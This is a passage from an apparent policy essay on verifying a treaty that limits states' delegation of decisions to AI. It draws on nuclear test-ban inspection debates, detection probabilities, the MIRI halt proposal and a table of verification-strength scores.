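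**An equal margin.** Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side has 100. The two states could likewise each be allowed to delegate 5 percent of their reserved decisions. Neither would then need to hide small amounts of delegation kept as insurance, and a cheater would have to delegate 10 percent to exceed the limit by as much as 5 percent exceeds a limit of zero. If the second 5 percent were worth half as much as the first, the cheater's extra growth rate would fall by half.

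But delegation may not have diminishing returns. Pistillo and colleagues expect each further step to speed up research more than the last. If so, the margin would make cheating more attractive. The margin would also make cheating harder to detect. With it, a complying state would produce 72 suspicious records a year and a cheater 96, and the yearly chance of detection would fall from 81 percent to about two-thirds.

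### Three inspections or seven

When neither more access nor a different limit is enough, governments may argue over how much certainty they need. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

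The number of inspections the United States asked for had fallen quickly. TIME dates a proposal for 20 to 1960. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. The request fell to seven that February. Better seismology explained some of the decline, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a Soviet negotiator's conclusion that if Washington could cut its figure in half, the original had never had any basis.

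In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), U.S. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that there would be about 60 suspicious events a year and thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough. If inspectors chose among 60 events at random, three inspections would have a 5 percent chance of including a particular secret test, and seven would have a 12 percent chance.

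Inspectors who chose the right event still had to search the right area and find proof there. Smith calculated that five inspections would give about one chance in 100 of discovering a violation, and that six would give three in 100 under more generous assumptions. With 60 events to choose from, the lower estimate implies that inspectors who chose the right event would find proof about one time in eight. At that rate, three inspections would have only about a 4 percent chance of exposing a series of six secret tests, and seven would have only about an 8 percent chance.

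British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan complained of a "deadlock based upon the question of number" and suggested settling on about five inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That compromise might not have produced a complete test ban, because the Soviets believed inspection was a form of spying. Khrushchev had told Kennedy in January that he considered inspections unnecessary and offered them only for the sake of an agreement. When the final talks opened in July, he refused to allow any, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

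### Judging the total or every breach

One response to gradual cheating is to keep the adequacy standard but apply it to the accumulated advantage rather than to each transfer of decisions alone. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reasoned this way. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), he thought the Soviets could probably hide one test or a few, but that a "meaningful series" could be discovered. This approach lets governments overlook trivial breaches and focus on what could harm a state.

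CIA director John McCone disagreed with the factual claim. He believed the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several locations, escape detection and still learn something of military value. Foster's standard could not settle that dispute. It would be harder to apply to delegation, where governments might disagree about both the size of the lead and the chance of detecting it.

A stricter government would treat every breach as serious. The case for doing so is stronger for delegation than it was for missiles. Under accelerating growth, the lead is only 3.4 percent at the last moment when an alarm still leaves time to respond, so a government that waits for a large violation will respond too late. Small breaches may also form a pattern, which was part of the case for effective verification in the 1980s.

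This standard has to distinguish a breach from a suspicious record. An honest state produces about 48 suspicious records a year, and the agreement would soon collapse if its rival treated each one as a violation. A more workable rule would require a correction for every proven breach and penalties only for a pattern of breaches.

### Near-certainty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. They want to halt its development until it is safe, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments already take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

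Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Each party must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". That wording doesn't require certainty, but a government that thought a violation could kill everyone would need to be almost certain before it was satisfied.

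The rule for accusations used earlier makes this demanding. If missing a real violation is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false accusation, a government should accuse its rival whenever the probability of cheating exceeds 0.1 percent. If the prior probability of cheating is 5 percent, a state that has just passed the yearly test still has a 1 percent chance of being a cheater, so its rival would have to accuse it anyway. The test would have to catch about 98 percent of cheaters to bring that chance down to 0.1 percent.

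In the example, roughly doubling the sample to 400 files a month for a year would achieve this without more false alarms, so random error is not the main obstacle to near-certainty. But the calculation covers only a cheater whose violation raises the visible rate to 3 percent. A larger sample would not help if a state kept decisions out of the log or moved its work to a secret laboratory.

A halt would avoid part of this difficulty because it bans all large training runs, so inspectors would not have to find out who approved them. It is a stricter standard, but it also bans a more visible activity. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and that verification could leak secrets. They accept this because they consider racing more dangerous. A government that thought extinction very unlikely would have little reason to agree.

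Severe danger has not reliably led states to accept strict verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues compared 31 arms control agreements in *Trust but Quantify*, a project from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification measures, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions.

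| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Wan and colleagues think that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. This is suggestive, but Wan and colleagues chose the weights behind the scores, and technology may explain some of the differences. The Biological Weapons Convention covers equipment that can make beer or vaccines as well as weapons, which would be hard to inspect under any political conditions. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, so New START scores high even though inspections in Russia did not continue after 2022.

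### Adequacy as a political settlement

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that judging another state's cooperation is a political problem in its own right. States agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the agreement and believe that workable checks won't have intolerable drawbacks. Opponents make the technical difficulties worse to block the agreement. On this view, adequacy is a political agreement about how much risk to tolerate.

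The dispute of 1963 fits this account. Both sides chose numbers that their own technical estimates could not justify. Even the American scientists who reviewed the technical evidence in 1961 warned, in Fisk's *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, that this was not a problem on which "positions should be controlled by the technical issues". *The politics of verification* (1993), an article about the later talks on limiting underground tests, describes opponents of a test ban who misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then called it a fatal flaw.

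Gallagher's view is also practical because it helps negotiators focus on the people whose consent they need. If legislators will reject any agreement with a known way to cheat, 800 files a month may not satisfy them any more than 200 would. Gallagher therefore wants verification to reassure the parties as well as deter them, and wants the parties to make more decisions about it together.

A settlement can still rest on factual errors. Two governments may decide to tolerate a 19 percent chance of missing a cheater, but if the cheater's lead will become dangerous in 12.5 months, they can't make it 22 by agreeing on that figure. Daley recognizes this and wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to numbers. The scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades. For a delegation limit, experts would have to repeat the tests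 every time AI improved enough to change the advantage gained from hidden delegation.
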